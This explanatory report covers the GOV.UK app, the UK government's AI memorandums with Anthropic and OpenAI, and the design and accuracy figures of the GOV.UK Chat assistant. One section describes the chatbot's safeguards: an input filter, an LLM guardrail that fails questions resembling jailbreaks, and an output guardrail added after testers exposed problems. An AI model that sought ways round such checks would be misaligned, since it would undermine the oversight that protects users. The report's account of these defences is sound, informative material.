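# The GOV.UK app and the UK government's plans for AI assistants in public services

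## The GOV.UK app: what was launched and who has used it

GOV.UK is the UK government's single website for guidance and services, where people look up tax rules, apply for passports or find out which benefits they can claim. The Government Digital Service (GDS), the government's in-house digital team, launched it in 2012. The site has 700,000 pages, 80,000 of them guidance, according to *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (Trendall, 2026). In July 2025 GDS released a smartphone app for the site, and in March 2026 it added a chatbot to the app.

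For years GDS had refused to build apps. In March 2013 it told government web teams "by default, no apps" and put its effort into web pages that adapt to screen size. Computer Weekly's *Why the Gov.uk App could (maybe, possibly...) be a turning point* describes that decision as limiting in hindsight. Phones accounted for 13% of visits to GOV.UK in 2012 and 61% by December 2025, according to Government Digital Service's *How people used GOV.UK in 2025* (2026).

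The government first announced an app in October 2021, Tech Monitor reported. The app that was eventually released came from a later plan, the Blueprint for modern digital government. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), then the parent department of the Government Digital Service (GDS), published it in January 2025. The Blueprint named five "kickstarter" projects as early demonstrations of better online services. They included the app; GOV.UK Wallet, which stores official documents such as a driving licence on a phone; and, according to GDS's *GOV.UK has entered the chat* (2025), the chatbot GOV.UK Chat. In a January 2025 press release, *Digital driving licence coming this year*, ministers presented the app and the wallet alongside a wider reform of public-sector technology that they hoped would save £45 billion.

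A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that is trained on text and writes answers to prompts. GOV.UK Chat uses an LLM called Claude, made by Anthropic. An AI agent is a system that takes several steps towards a goal and may use tools or act for the user. For example, an agent might fill in a form for someone, whereas a chatbot would explain how to do it.

### The app at launch

GDS began with a closed test in spring 2025 and invited about 5,000 people to take part, Tech Monitor reported. Roughly 1,300 did, according to Particle.news' *UK Launches Public Beta of Gov.uk App for Citizen Services*, a news digest and not a very reliable source.

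The public beta, a release open to everyone while development continues, followed on 1 July 2025 for people aged 16 and over. Users sign in with GOV.UK One Login, the single account for government services, then build a home page from any of 11 topics, including benefits, driving and transport, and retirement. They can enter a postcode to get links to the local council's services. The app has an AI-powered search. It also keeps a record of past searches and pages opened, which the Government Digital Service's *Insights from the first five months of the GOV.UK app public beta* (2025) describes.

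The first version of the app only directed people to existing government web pages, as Booth (2025) reported for the Guardian in *Gov.uk app launches today with limited functionality*. Its advantage over a phone's browser was mostly convenience, as it gave users a tidier starting point and a record of earlier visits. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, acknowledged these limits, telling the paper, "The design is not as we would like it to be." He also did not want to claim that the service was "fully where we want to be", according to Biometric Update's *GOV.UK App goes live in beta form*.

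One Login has a longer and more troubled history than the app. Its predecessor, GOV.UK Verify, began in 2012 and cost over £250 million before the government abandoned it, Computer Weekly reported. One Login drew a warning in November 2022 about "serious data protection failings", and a security test in March 2025 found that attackers could compromise it. When the app came out, GDS had not published its assessment of One Login's data protection risks. GDS promised a "digestible version" for the autumn and argued that publishing the full text would create security problems.

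Despite this, the system kept growing, and by March 2026 it covered 227 services and had verified over 15 million identities, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Electronic Government* (2026). Its contact centre had received just over a million enquiries since October 2024, including complaints and reports of technical faults as well as ordinary questions.

### What ministers promised and when it arrived

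Most of the features ministers advertised at launch were not yet available. In *Public services put in your pocket with trial GOV.UK App launched today* (2025), DSIT promised the chatbot for later in 2025. It also promised two additions to GOV.UK Wallet, a digital veterans' card that autumn and a pilot of a digital driving licence by the end of the year. DSIT gave no dates for notifications reminding people about passports and the MOT, the annual roadworthiness test for vehicles. It also gave no date for managing benefits in the app, saying work on this would start once the chatbot was in place. When asked in Parliament for the date of the "full version", a minister said only that features would arrive "over time", according to Parallel Parliament's *Electronic Government* (2025).

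The chatbot was promised for 2025 but arrived late. GDS piloted it in the app in autumn 2025, switched it on for app users without publicity on 26 March 2026, and launched it officially on 14 May, according to its *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). App users therefore got the chatbot about three months after the end of 2025, and the official launch came more than four months after.

Users can opt in to notifications about updates and deadlines, but these are mostly not the kind that Kyle described. To remind users that their MOT is due, the app must hold their vehicle's record, and the Government Digital Service (GDS) did not plan to start testing a view of Driver and Vehicle Licensing Agency (DVLA) records until July 2026. It hoped to widen access "later this year", according to its *GOV.UK app* (2026). As of November 2026, the GDS roadmap gave March 2027 as the launch date for this driving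 feature, including its personal reminders.

The veterans' card launched in October 2025, meeting the autumn date, though in May GDS was still aiming for summer (Government Digital Service, *GOV.UK Wallet*, 2025). *Making the government’s first digital wallet a reality* (Government Digital Service, 2026) reports that more than 15,000 veterans had added the card to their phones by January 2026. The UK has almost two million veterans, so take-up after three months was under 1%.

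The driving licence met its deadline only as a private trial, which GDS began in December 2025 with a small group of its own and DVLA staff. A public rollout in England, Wales and Scotland was planned for 2026, according to Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Wallet*, the wallet's page in the roadmap. Heidi Alexander, the transport secretary, repeated the 2026 date, according to IBTimes UK's *Is Physical UK Driving Licence Being Phased Out?*.

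Both documents are held in the separate One Login app, not the GOV.UK app, and GDS does not plan to call that store GOV.UK Wallet until it holds more credentials. *First app version of GOV.UK website launches* (Markson, 2025) reported that the wallet would be separate at first and join the app later, but the date for this is still undecided. In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, scrapped the national digital ID scheme that the wallet was also meant to support, but the wallet survived. *UK guidance indicates only gov’t digital ID wallet will get primary credentials* (Burt, 2026) reported that government guidance in September indicated that only this wallet would hold primary credentials, while private verification firms would work with credentials derived from them. *UK lawmakers grapple with divide between working digital ID sector, future plans* (Burt, 2026) reported that the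 wallet's architecture was still being debated a few days later.

Access to benefits is furthest behind. Kyle had spoken of tracking childcare credits "just as you do your bank account". GDS's roadmap lists access to benefits under "progress so far", dated March 2026 onwards, but the entry is in the future tense ("you'll be able to access and manage benefits") and gives no launch date.

### Downloads, users and visits

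GDS forecast 5,000 to 10,000 users for a first beta, rising to millions over time, according to UKAuthority's *GDS sets out core functions for GOV.UK app*. The app has easily passed the beta forecast but is still far short of millions. It had been downloaded 140,000 times by early October 2025, almost 260,000 times by 24 November and 316,000 times by the end of December. Trendall reported 563,000 registered users in May 2026, and GDS reported over 600,000 downloads on 1 July, the app's first anniversary.

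That averages about 50,000 downloads a month, without a large publicity campaign. The campaign was due in September 2025 but had not begun by late November, according to PublicTechnology's *GOV.UK App passes 250,000 downloads* (2025). In the published figures, downloads rose fastest in the seven weeks from early October, by about 120,000, when the website's homepage had a prominent link to the app. PublicTechnology calculated in November that the app had reached one in 211 of the UK's 55 million adults. 600,000 downloads would be about one for every 90 adults, but the share of adults reached would be somewhat lower because one person can download the app twice. The NHS App, the health service's equivalent, had 34 million users by mid-2025.

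Downloads also overstate use. Baroness Lloyd, a minister, estimated "over 230,000 active users" as of 16 March 2026, in an answer carried by Parallel Parliament's *Electronic Government* (2026). By then about 135,000 people had agreed to analytics tracking, and on average about 23,000 of them used the app each month. That average probably includes the early months, when the app had few users, so it somewhat understates use by March. Still, it suggests that many people install the app and seldom open it. Lloyd added that the government had set no numerical targets for growth in 2026–27.

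What people do inside the app is harder to pin down, because GDS sees only those who consent to tracking and has changed how it reports the results:

| Measure | First five months (to late November 2025) | End of December 2025 | First anniversary (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who customise the app | over 80% | 85% | "more than half" |
| Returning users | 44% | 46% | not given |
| Users of the local services function | not given | not given | 20% |

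The fall from 85% to "more than half" may mean that later users put less effort into their home page than the early enthusiasts did. It may just as easily reflect a different way of counting, and GDS didn't explain the change when it gave the new figure. A GDS analyst told a reader of the five-month review that returning users had averaged 7.7 sessions each by December.

Nearly everyone who deals with the government online still uses the website, which DSIT said had 88 million visits a month when the app launched. App downloads can't be usefully compared with website visits, because a person downloads an app once but may visit a website every day. But even if all 230,000 active users had opened the app every day, they would have made about 7 million visits a month, less than a tenth of the website's traffic.

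### Complaints, and who can use the app

A reader called Dan complained in a comment on the anniversary post that official enthusiasm did not match "the current poor ratings and reviews on the app stores". GDS did not dispute the ratings. It replied that the reviews show people want "more personalisation and features that work for them", and that it hoped scores would improve as more people benefited from the app.

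The app's limited functions probably explain part of the problem. Computer Weekly called the launch version "incredibly basic" and doubted that it was much better than what GDS could have built in 2013. A respondent to GDS's survey disliked "how the app mostly just links to web pages". GDS accepted this criticism in December 2025 and promised to look for a better balance and to work with departments on services that run inside the app.

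Another commenter, Chris, asked what GDS had designed for people without a smartphone. GDS answered that the information on GOV.UK is available in any web browser and that it plans to explore putting the chatbot on the website too. This is a fair answer for most of the app, which opens the website's own pages, but a weaker one for GOV.UK Chat, which only app users can reach. Some smartphone owners may be unable to use the app, because it requires iOS 16 or Android 10, according to Computer Weekly's *Gov.uk chatbot makes government services faster to access*. The magazine also found faults listed in the app's accessibility statement, including that Android users who navigate with an external keyboard cannot select individual links in the chatbot's answers.

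Ministers have replied more broadly that other routes will stay open. Ian Murray, then a DSIT minister, told MPs in February 2026 that departments would keep offline, phone and assisted routes, and that "no essential service will become digital-only without suitable support" (Parallel Parliament, *Electronic Government*, 2026). The government repeated the assurance about helplines when it launched the chatbot (*Millions to get faster, easier access to government support*, 2026).

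GDS announced the app as "available for anyone in the UK to download", but its roadmap limits the initiative to "England and Wales only". Both statements can be true if people anywhere in the UK can download the app but GDS intends to build in services only for England and Wales. GDS does not give a reason for the limit, but it may be that Scotland and Northern Ireland run many of their own public services. The roadmap page for the wallet describes it as UK-wide.

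### The break-up of DSIT

Burnham broke up DSIT in his first week in office. Under the plan in the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), dated 22 July, GDS and digital identity policy moved to an enlarged Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS). The Cabinet Office took over AI strategy, public-sector AI adoption and the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests AI models for security risks. The team that builds the app and its chatbot therefore answers to DCMS, while the Cabinet Office is responsible for public-sector AI and for AISI, which helped test the chatbot before release.

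The government argues that technology and innovation "are not separate sectors of our economy" and belong inside the departments whose work depends on them. It moved AI adoption to the centre because it considers adoption urgent. It says DCMS brings culture and technology together and will keep modernising public services through GDS.

Critics doubt that DCMS has enough influence for the job. Ball (2026) argued in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* that GDS had its early successes after 2011 because the Cabinet Office backed it and could push reluctant departments into line, whereas DCMS is "traditionally a minnow". However, GDS was already part of DSIT when it launched the app, so it had lost the Cabinet Office's direct backing before Burnham arrived. In July 2026 it lost a parent department whose main business was technology. Rachel Coldicutt, a technology consultant,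 told Ball that she expected plans for digital public services to "recede" while DCMS concentrated on online safety. An article in Civil Service World's *Digital disruption* (2026) called the abolition of DSIT "baffling" in terms of digital transformation.

Even so, few people admired DSIT without reservation. Gavin Freeguard, formerly of the Institute for Government, a think tank, listed low morale, "perpetual restructuring" and slow progress among its faults. Another restructuring seems a poor way to address the second of these. One consultant who works with the government told Ball that he expected to get nothing done before September or October.

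On 6 August Chi Onwurah, who chairs a parliamentary committee, complained that the distribution of DSIT's teams "remains unconfirmed" by ministers, according to Civil Service World's *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup* (2026). In November the app's roadmap still named GDS as the team responsible, so the work has not moved to another team.

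## The memorandums with Anthropic and OpenAI

In February 2025, almost five months before the app came out, DSIT signed a memorandum of understanding, a statement of shared intentions, with Anthropic. In July 2025, three weeks after the launch, it signed a much broader one with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Anthropic has since supplied the model behind GOV.UK Chat, and in January 2026 the government selected the company for the pilot of a careers agent. The OpenAI memorandum has led to much less.

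### What the two texts contain

Peter Kyle and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) on 13 February, and the department published it the next day. The two sides state that they "are collaborating to explore" how AI tools could improve online access to government information and services. The principles for this work are responsiveness to public needs, privacy and trust, but only the government undertakes to prioritise them. Anthropic made Claude the focus of the collaboration in its own announcement, though the memorandum does not mention Claude.

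The two sides also agreed to continue their research with AISI into what AI systems can do and what security risks they bring. The rest is a list of things to explore:

- scientific research, building on British strengths in "R&D and data assets"
- the supply chain for advanced AI and the UK's future infrastructure
- support for start-ups and universities
- use of the Anthropic Economic Index, which tracks AI's effects on work by analysing anonymised conversations with Claude.

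Kyle signed the OpenAI memorandum with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. In DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), published on 21 July, they agreed to look for uses of AI "throughout government and the private sector", including helping civil servants work faster and helping small businesses and citizens find their way around public services. Joint projects might extend to justice, defence and security, and education technology, and there might also be skills workshops and efforts to involve the public. OpenAI is to help identify "potential routes" to the government's infrastructure goals, perhaps by taking part in AI Growth Zones, the areas the government has chosen for data centres. The last section covers sharing technical information about models and their risks, possibly through a new programme with AISI.

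The wording gets weaker as the subject gets more concrete. Each working section of the OpenAI text opens with something the parties "will" do, usually to identify or improve understanding of something, and then lists specific activities under "may". The data-centre passage, for example, "may include exploring" a role in the Growth Zones, so OpenAI could ignore the zones completely without departing from the text. OpenAI (2025) described the contents as "non-binding commitments to explore".

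| | Anthropic, February 2025 | OpenAI, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Online government information and services; AI security; science, supply chains, start-ups, economic data | Civil service, small businesses, public services, justice, defence and security, education technology; data centres; AI security |
| What the company says it will do | Explore AI tools for public services with DSIT; continue research with AISI | Help identify uses for AI and routes to new infrastructure; work on understanding security risks |
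| What the government says it will do | The same joint work, putting public needs, privacy and trust first | The same joint work |
| Money | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Data | Privacy as a principle; UK data assets as a strength to build on; no terms of access | Technical information about models; no terms for public data |
| Exclusivity | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Duration | No end or review date | No end or review date |
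| Reporting | No duty to publish results | No duty to publish results |

Neither memorandum sets targets, dates or reporting duties, so neither provides a way to judge whether the partnership has worked. DSIT also signed similar documents with competitors, which it was free to do because neither memorandum has an exclusivity clause. In a March 2026 answer, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, listed memorandums with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Nvidia, Cohere and Anthropic (Parallel Parliament, *Government Departments*, 2026). The voice AI company ElevenLabs followed in June. Stan's *UK signs AI deal with ElevenLabs for public service voice AI* (2026) describes that as the fifth such deal, although Narayan had already listed five.

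### The closing clause

Both memorandums end with the same two sentences. The first describes the document as "voluntary, not legally binding, and without prejudice to any binding agreements". Either side can therefore withdraw, and neither can sue the other for failing to act on the memorandum. Any contract between them, existing or future, is unaffected. The second, "It does not prejudice against future procurement decisions", presumably means that signing neither helps nor hurts the company when the government later buys something.

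Under such a memorandum, officials and company staff can meet, run workshops, compare research and plan projects. It doesn't authorise them to spend money or hand over personal data. In September 2025, Narayan told an MP that the OpenAI memorandum "does not grant access to public data or commit the Government to any expenditure" (Parallel Parliament, *OpenAI*, 2025).

The memorandums contain no price, term or rules on liability, all of which a purchase needs. Even a free pilot needs a separate agreement once real users are involved, to establish who is responsible for their data and for wrong answers. UK data protection law requires a contract or similar legal instrument before a company processes personal data on a department's behalf.

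A notice on Contracts Finder (2025), the government's register of contracts, gives an example of an actual purchase. The Ministry of Justice bought a "Foundational AI Tool Licence" from the reseller CDW for up to £6.75 million, for two years from October 2025, through an existing framework agreement. The notice does not name the product, so it isn't evidence of spending on any particular company's AI.

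### What followed from each

In March 2026 an MP asked whether the government had agreed "specific, measurable deliverables" with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Narayan named none, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He said, as examples of work under way, that Anthropic was developing an AI assistant for GOV.UK and OpenAI was working with the Ministry of Justice.

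He also said that both companies had fixed "dozens" of vulnerabilities found with AISI's help before releasing their models. That is the most concrete benefit the government has claimed, but it is hard to credit to the memorandums, because AISI was working with both companies before they signed and Narayan did not say what the memorandums had added. In an answer on 3 December 2026 (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026), a Foreign Office minister said that AISI keeps strong relationships with developers including Anthropic and still tests leading models before deployment.

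The clause on online services in Anthropic's memorandum has produced some results, and the security research has continued. There appears to be no public record of results from the clauses on supply chains, scientific research or the Economic Index.

Before the government signed the memorandum with OpenAI, the company's technology already powered several tools in Humphrey, a set of AI tools for civil servants, and a chatbot that gave small businesses advice from GOV.UK. Consult, which sorts the public's responses to consultations, also ran on an OpenAI model, GPT-4o, according to DSIT's *OpenAI to expand UK office and work with government departments*.

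In response to a freedom of information request from the consultancy Valliance, DSIT said it had "not undertaken any trials under the memorandum of understanding for OpenAI". UKTN's *No OpenAI trials have taken place since signing of UK MoU* (2026) reported this in March, more than seven months after the signing. By June, The Next Web was reporting that the OpenAI deal had "produced nothing". That claim goes further than DSIT's reply, which covered only the department's own trials under that memorandum.

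Another department, the Ministry of Justice, did adopt ChatGPT. In October 2025, after a pilot, it agreed to give 2,500 staff access to ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for organisations, Computer Weekly reported. The deal was made under a separate memorandum, but OpenAI's *The next chapter for UK sovereign AI* (2025) presented it as "building on this momentum" from the July agreement. That connection is loose, and the ministry might have adopted ChatGPT without the July agreement.

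OpenAI also began letting business customers store their data in the UK. The government credited this to OpenAI's partnership with the ministry, in a press release quoted by Kirkwood (2025) in *Despite Risks, the UK’s Justice System Will Be Powered by ChatGPT*. The storage option probably explains why Narayan described the partnership as supporting "businesses with AI innovation".

OpenAI paused Stargate UK, its data-centre project, on 9 April 2026 and blamed regulation and the cost of energy. It had announced the project in September 2025 with the chipmaker Nvidia and the British company Nscale. They planned to install 8,000 GPUs, the chips that run AI models, at sites in north-east England and to expand to 31,000 over time, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026) reported that the company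 was also cutting back its spending plans ahead of a stock market listing, so British conditions may be only part of the reason.

The project may never have been firm. In July 2026 the Guardian found that OpenAI had apparently never visited a key site (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds*). Official records showed no meetings between OpenAI or Nscale and the local authorities in North Tyneside, according to a Chinese summary of the investigation, 凤凰网's *英国“星际之门”项目被曝为“空头支票”，OpenAI从未实地考察核心选址* (2026). Nscale said that its chief commercial officer had been to the area. People familiar with the planning told the Guardian that the government had rushed the companies into an arrangement because it wanted a big announcement for Donald Trump's visit. In response, OpenAI repeated its April statement that it would go ahead when conditions allowed.

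Stargate UK was one of the company pledges, worth £31 billion in total, that accompanied the UK–US Tech Prosperity Deal, which rests on an informal memorandum. Kirkwood (2026) reports in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* that talks on the deal had restarted by October 2026 but remained stuck on Britain's digital services tax and online safety rules.

The government doesn't appear to have said which department is responsible for either memorandum now that DSIT has been broken up. The Cabinet Office is the most likely, because it now leads on AI. Narayan now has roles in both the Cabinet Office and the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, which the Cabinet Office says supports innovative firms. DCMS, however, is responsible for the GOV.UK work with Anthropic.

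### The argument over dependence on US suppliers

Critics immediately complained that the OpenAI memorandum was vague. Engadget's *OpenAI is getting closer with the UK government* called its tasks "ultimately vague", and Martha Dark of Foxglove, a campaign group, said it showed a "credulous approach to big tech's increasingly dodgy sales pitch". The government's later answers have mostly proved them right, since it could name no measurable deliverables and its technology department had run no trials. The defence that a memorandum only starts a conversation is reasonable, but it is hard to reconcile with ministers' claims at the signing. Kyle said the partnership would create well-paid jobs, drive investment in infrastructure and give the country "agency" over how AI develops.

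The worry about public data is a weaker objection to these memorandums. Neither gives a company access to such data, and Narayan pointed out that data protection law and the Information Commissioner's powers apply to OpenAI as to everyone else. The risk would come with later contracts. The Anthropic memorandum's reference to British "data assets" suggests that talks about access to public data were at least conceivable.

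Influence before a tender is a harder problem. The closing clause keeps later competitions formally open, but a company that has spent months working out with officials what AI could do for a service will know more about the job than its rivals. Some arrangements are never put out to tender. When Google Cloud agreed in July 2025 to train civil servants for free, a government source told the Guardian that there had been no public tender "as no money was changing hands". Kirkwood (2025), in *UK Deepens Dependence on US Tech with New OpenAI Partnership*, argued that Kyle's closeness to such companies might be giving them an advantage, and that OpenAI's guidance would probably favour start-ups that use its technology.

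Personal ties add to the suspicion. In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan about Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister who had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic. Clifford intended to stay on as chair of ARIA, a public body that funds research, much of it on AI. Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest" in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, 2026). She did not allege in the letter that Clifford had influenced any purchase.

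On fairness, the government points to its AI Commercial Strategy, which is meant to help departments choose how to buy AI and to support smaller British firms. When an MP asked how many of the memorandums were with UK-based companies, Narayan gave no number but said that all five companies had a "significant office presence or headquarters" there. Only Google DeepMind has its main base in Britain, and it belongs to the American company Alphabet.

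The strongest argument against relying on American models comes from June 2026, when the US government, citing national security, barred foreign users from Anthropic's most advanced models, and Anthropic suspended them (Alencar, 2026, *Trump ban on AI access to foreign users*). Ingham (2026) reported in *Cut off from the world's most powerful AI, Britain leans on Trump* that Downing Street lobbied for an exemption. The next day, Koopman (2026) reported in *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* that White House officials saw "zero chance" of one. Access returned on 1 July.

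The ban covered only the newest Claude models, so a British service on an older one could have kept running. Information Matters' *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #3* therefore seems to overstate the effect when it claims that any British hospital or bank relying on Claude had lost the service. The newsletter is right on the larger point that the US government switched off a product British organisations were paying for, and that they had nowhere in Britain to appeal. The memorandum with Anthropic gave the UK government no claim to continued access. OpenAI's models carry a similar risk, since the company decided in late June to give its newest one first to partners approved by the US government.

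Days before the ban, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026) described dependence on overseas technology as "a weakness for adversaries to exploit" and found the government "worryingly comfortable" with a few large suppliers. Its examples were Palantir, Microsoft and AWS, so the reliance on large suppliers is older than the AI memorandums. Computer Weekly's *SIT Committee urges Palantir exit in push to end US cloud grip* reports that the MPs wanted a "period of over-correction", with compulsory re-tendering and open source standards. In September, a founder of GOV.UK also warned that Britain could become "dangerously dependent" on foreign AI companies (Koopman, 2026, *GOV.UK founder warns Britain is 'dangerously dependent' on foreign AI*).

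Kyle replied in 2025 that Britain could not get the benefits of AI "without companies like OpenAI". This is hard to dispute for the most capable models. OpenAI also presents its British data storage as a form of sovereignty, but that determines only where the data is held. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* examined whether such products reduce dependence or only change its form. According to CIO Dive's summary of the findings, OpenAI's version may widen local access to its models without giving customers more control over the underlying systems.

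Being able to switch suppliers offers more protection, and GOV.UK Chat can change models. That helps if one company fails or raises its prices, but less if Washington restricts several American companies at once. The government has also started to fund alternatives. SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government’s AI Sovereignty Plan* describes its £1.1 billion AI sovereignty plan, and HM Treasury's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* (August 2026) announces a competition for British start-ups to improve public services. The competition is worth about 0.4% of the over £26 billion that the public sector spends on digital technology each year.

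## GOV.UK Chat: how it works and how well it answers

GDS built the first prototype of GOV.UK Chat in July 2023 using OpenAI's technology. By the time it tested the chatbot in the app, in autumn 2025, it had switched to Claude, made by Anthropic, another American company.

### From prototype to launch

In late 2023, after several smaller tests, the Government Digital Service (GDS) invited 1,000 people to try the prototype. Most survey respondents liked it, but GDS's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) reported that the answers were not accurate enough for a government site. In a few cases the chatbot stated invented facts, mostly in reply to ambiguous or inappropriate questions. Some users also dismissed the risk of errors because they trusted the GOV.UK name. That may be harder to fix than the errors, because people have less reason to check a chatbot that is right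 more often.

The next test began in November 2024, through links on selected business pages of the website, according to *We're running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat* (2024) by the Government Digital Service (GDS). The government had planned for up to 15,000 business users, according to the press release *Government's experimental AI chatbot to help people set up small businesses*. The app pilot in October 2025 was much smaller. It was open only to iPhone users, because GDS distributed the test version through Apple's TestFlight. GDS's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) gives the main results of both pilots.

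| | Invited test, late 2023 | Web pilot, from November 2024 | App pilot, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,000 invited | 10,136 | 641 |
| Questions | not given | 23,838 | 2,670 |
| Model | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Survey responses | 157 | 576 | 45 |
| Found it useful | nearly 70% | not given | 73% |
| Satisfied | just under 65% | not given | 64% |

The release to all app users followed in March 2026.

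The government has explained only in outline why it chose Claude. According to Parallel Parliament, Baroness Lloyd told a fellow peer in October 2025 that GDS had considered models from several suppliers and weighed performance, security, data protection and cost. She did not name any British developer among them. In another answer on the site, about Anthropic's use of copyrighted works to train Claude, she acknowledged that the issue was important but did not describe any assessment of it.

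When a reader of the GDS blog asked why the team had not hosted an open model itself, Sam Dub, the lead product manager, replied that GDS had tested open source models and chosen the model that gave the most accurate answers at an acceptable speed. GDS has not published the scores, so outsiders can't tell how close the other models came, or whether the memorandum DSIT had signed with Anthropic affected the choice. DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat*, an official transparency record from October 2025, lists the procurement route as "Anthropic Joint Innovation Vehicle" without explaining the term. It describes Anthropic's role as general advice and engineering support.

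### One question, step by step

GOV.UK Chat uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system finds relevant documents and an LLM answers from them. An LLM working alone answers from its training data, which may be out of date. GDS, which did not train a model for the chatbot, keeps a searchable copy of GOV.UK content that updates whenever a department publishes or changes a page. The chatbot can therefore use a new childcare rule without the model being retrained.

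One question in GDS's screenshots is "How can I apply for free childcare?" A simple filter first rejects any question that contains patterns such as phone numbers, email addresses or card numbers. The childcare question passes and goes to a guardrail, a check that blocks unsafe text. According to the technical documentation in *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, this guardrail is itself a call to an LLM. It fails a question that looks like a jailbreak, an attempt to trick the system into giving a harmful or inappropriate answer, and passes the rest.

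An LLM then sorts the question by intent, a step that the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) calls question routing. The labels include greetings, requests for advice and questions that GOV.UK content can answer. If a question is ambiguous, the chatbot can ask the user to clarify it. The childcare question is clear enough to go on to the search.

The search covers "chunks", passages that usually consist of one heading and the text beneath it. GDS filters the site's 700,000 pages down to about 100,000, mainly by removing types of document likely to contain personal data, and splits those into roughly 700,000 chunks. An Amazon model called Titan converts each chunk and the user's question into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The system then retrieves the chunks whose numbers are closest to the question's. This method, called semantic search, could match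 "free childcare" to a passage on "funded hours" even though the phrases share no words.

An old announcement about childcare may be as similar in meaning to a user's question as the current guidance is. GDS therefore re-ranks the results, giving each type of document a weight so that more current and relevant material moves up the list.

Claude receives the top chunks, their page descriptions and headings, and instructions to answer only from GOV.UK guidance and cite what it uses. If the guidance covers only part of the question, the user gets a partial answer. Another guardrail, also an LLM call, then checks the draft against rules that prohibit, among other things, personal data, advice on anything illegal and political rhetoric. GDS decided to add this check in July 2024, after testers exposed problems that it didn't think better instructions could solve, according to *Output guardrails*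 (2024). If the draft passes, the user sees it with links to the source pages.

The help page *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025) says that the tool "only uses GOV.UK guidance to answer questions". The tool searches only that guidance, but its model can also draw on what it learned in training, and GDS can only instruct it not to. In 2024 GDS's lead data scientist, Matthew Gregory, wrote that such instructions had made the prototype rely "mainly" on the retrieved pages. RAG therefore makes invented facts less likely but can't rule them out. It also can't correct errors in the guidance, and GDS has told departments that the chatbot can only be as good as what they publish.

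### Why it turns away requests for advice

GOV.UK Chat can explain how to apply for free childcare, but it is not meant to tell a parent whether to take it. The routing step separates out requests for advice, and the final guardrail checks the draft answer for any advice. GDS doesn't explain the policy in detail. One likely reason is that good advice depends on a person's circumstances, and the chatbot has no access to anyone's tax or benefit records. According to the transparency record, the tool also makes no decisions and does not replace official advice.

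In practice, it is hard to separate general information from advice about a person's own case. *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support*, the launch press release, lists "What is Pension Credit and would I get it?" among the questions the tool can handle. The second half of that question is about the person's own case. The government sends people to tools such as the benefits eligibility checker for this, which is sensible but adds a step.

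Some pilot users wanted an adviser who could see their records. Many commenters on GDS's December 2025 post asked for similar help, such as changing a phone number, cancelling a visa application or getting into a childcare account. GDS hopes to eventually pass these users to departments' support staff within the same conversation.

### What "90% accurate" means

GDS reports that accuracy rose from 76% in its earliest benchmark to 90% across all topics. It credits both its data scientists and better underlying models. Subject experts and automated tools assess the answers, and an answer counts as accurate only if it meets all the standards of published GOV.UK content. GDS says that when answers fail, it is often because they cover only part of the question.

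The experts have included staff from HMRC (the tax authority) and content designers from GDS and other departments. The automated part uses LLMs to score answers on measures such as factual precision (how much of what an answer states is correct) and factual recall (how much of what it should state is there). Some tests use pairs of questions and ideal answers, which GDS has not published.

GDS doesn't say how many answers people scored, how many the software scored, or how often the two agreed. It also doesn't say whether the 76% and the 90% come from the same set of questions. If the later set was easier, that would explain part of the improvement. In March 2026 Lloyd said that "independent evaluation" was part of the assessment, according to Parallel Parliament, but she did not name an evaluator. The published accounts describe outside testing of security but don't mention any of accuracy.

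Accuracy also covers only the questions that get an answer. GOV.UK Chat answers 88% of those within its scope, so if both figures apply to the same questions, the results for every 100 would be:

- about 79 accurate answers
- about 9 faulty or incomplete answers
- 12 with no answer.

For deciding whether to rely on the chatbot, the 79% of questions it answered accurately is probably a better guide than the 90% accuracy rate among the answers it gave. The 12% of questions left unanswered are less worrying than the 9% answered inaccurately, because a person who gets no answer knows to look elsewhere. GDS reviewed answers to 1,338 in-scope questions in the app pilot, half of the 2,670 that users asked. It doesn't say whether the other half were out of scope or just not reviewed. If they were out of scope, the 88% answer rate applies to only half of the questions users asked.

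GDS also says that GOV.UK Chat scores higher on government questions than widely used consumer assistants, but it has published no figures for the comparison. The Open Data Institute, a research organisation, tested general models on more than 22,000 artificial "citizen queries" by comparing their replies with GOV.UK content. The results raised concerns about whether people can trust such chatbots on public services. These results make GDS's claim plausible, since a system that looks up the guidance should do better than one that may not, but they can't confirm it without a score for GOV.UK Chat on the same queries.

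### Usefulness and speed

The 73% who found the chatbot useful and the 64% who were satisfied almost certainly come from the 45 survey responses that GDS lists for the app pilot. The percentages match 33 and 29 responses out of 45. With so few responses, the margin of error is about 13 points for usefulness and 14 for satisfaction, so true satisfaction among similar users could be anywhere from about 50% to 78%. Only 7% of the pilot's users answered the survey, and they may have been unusually keen or annoyed.

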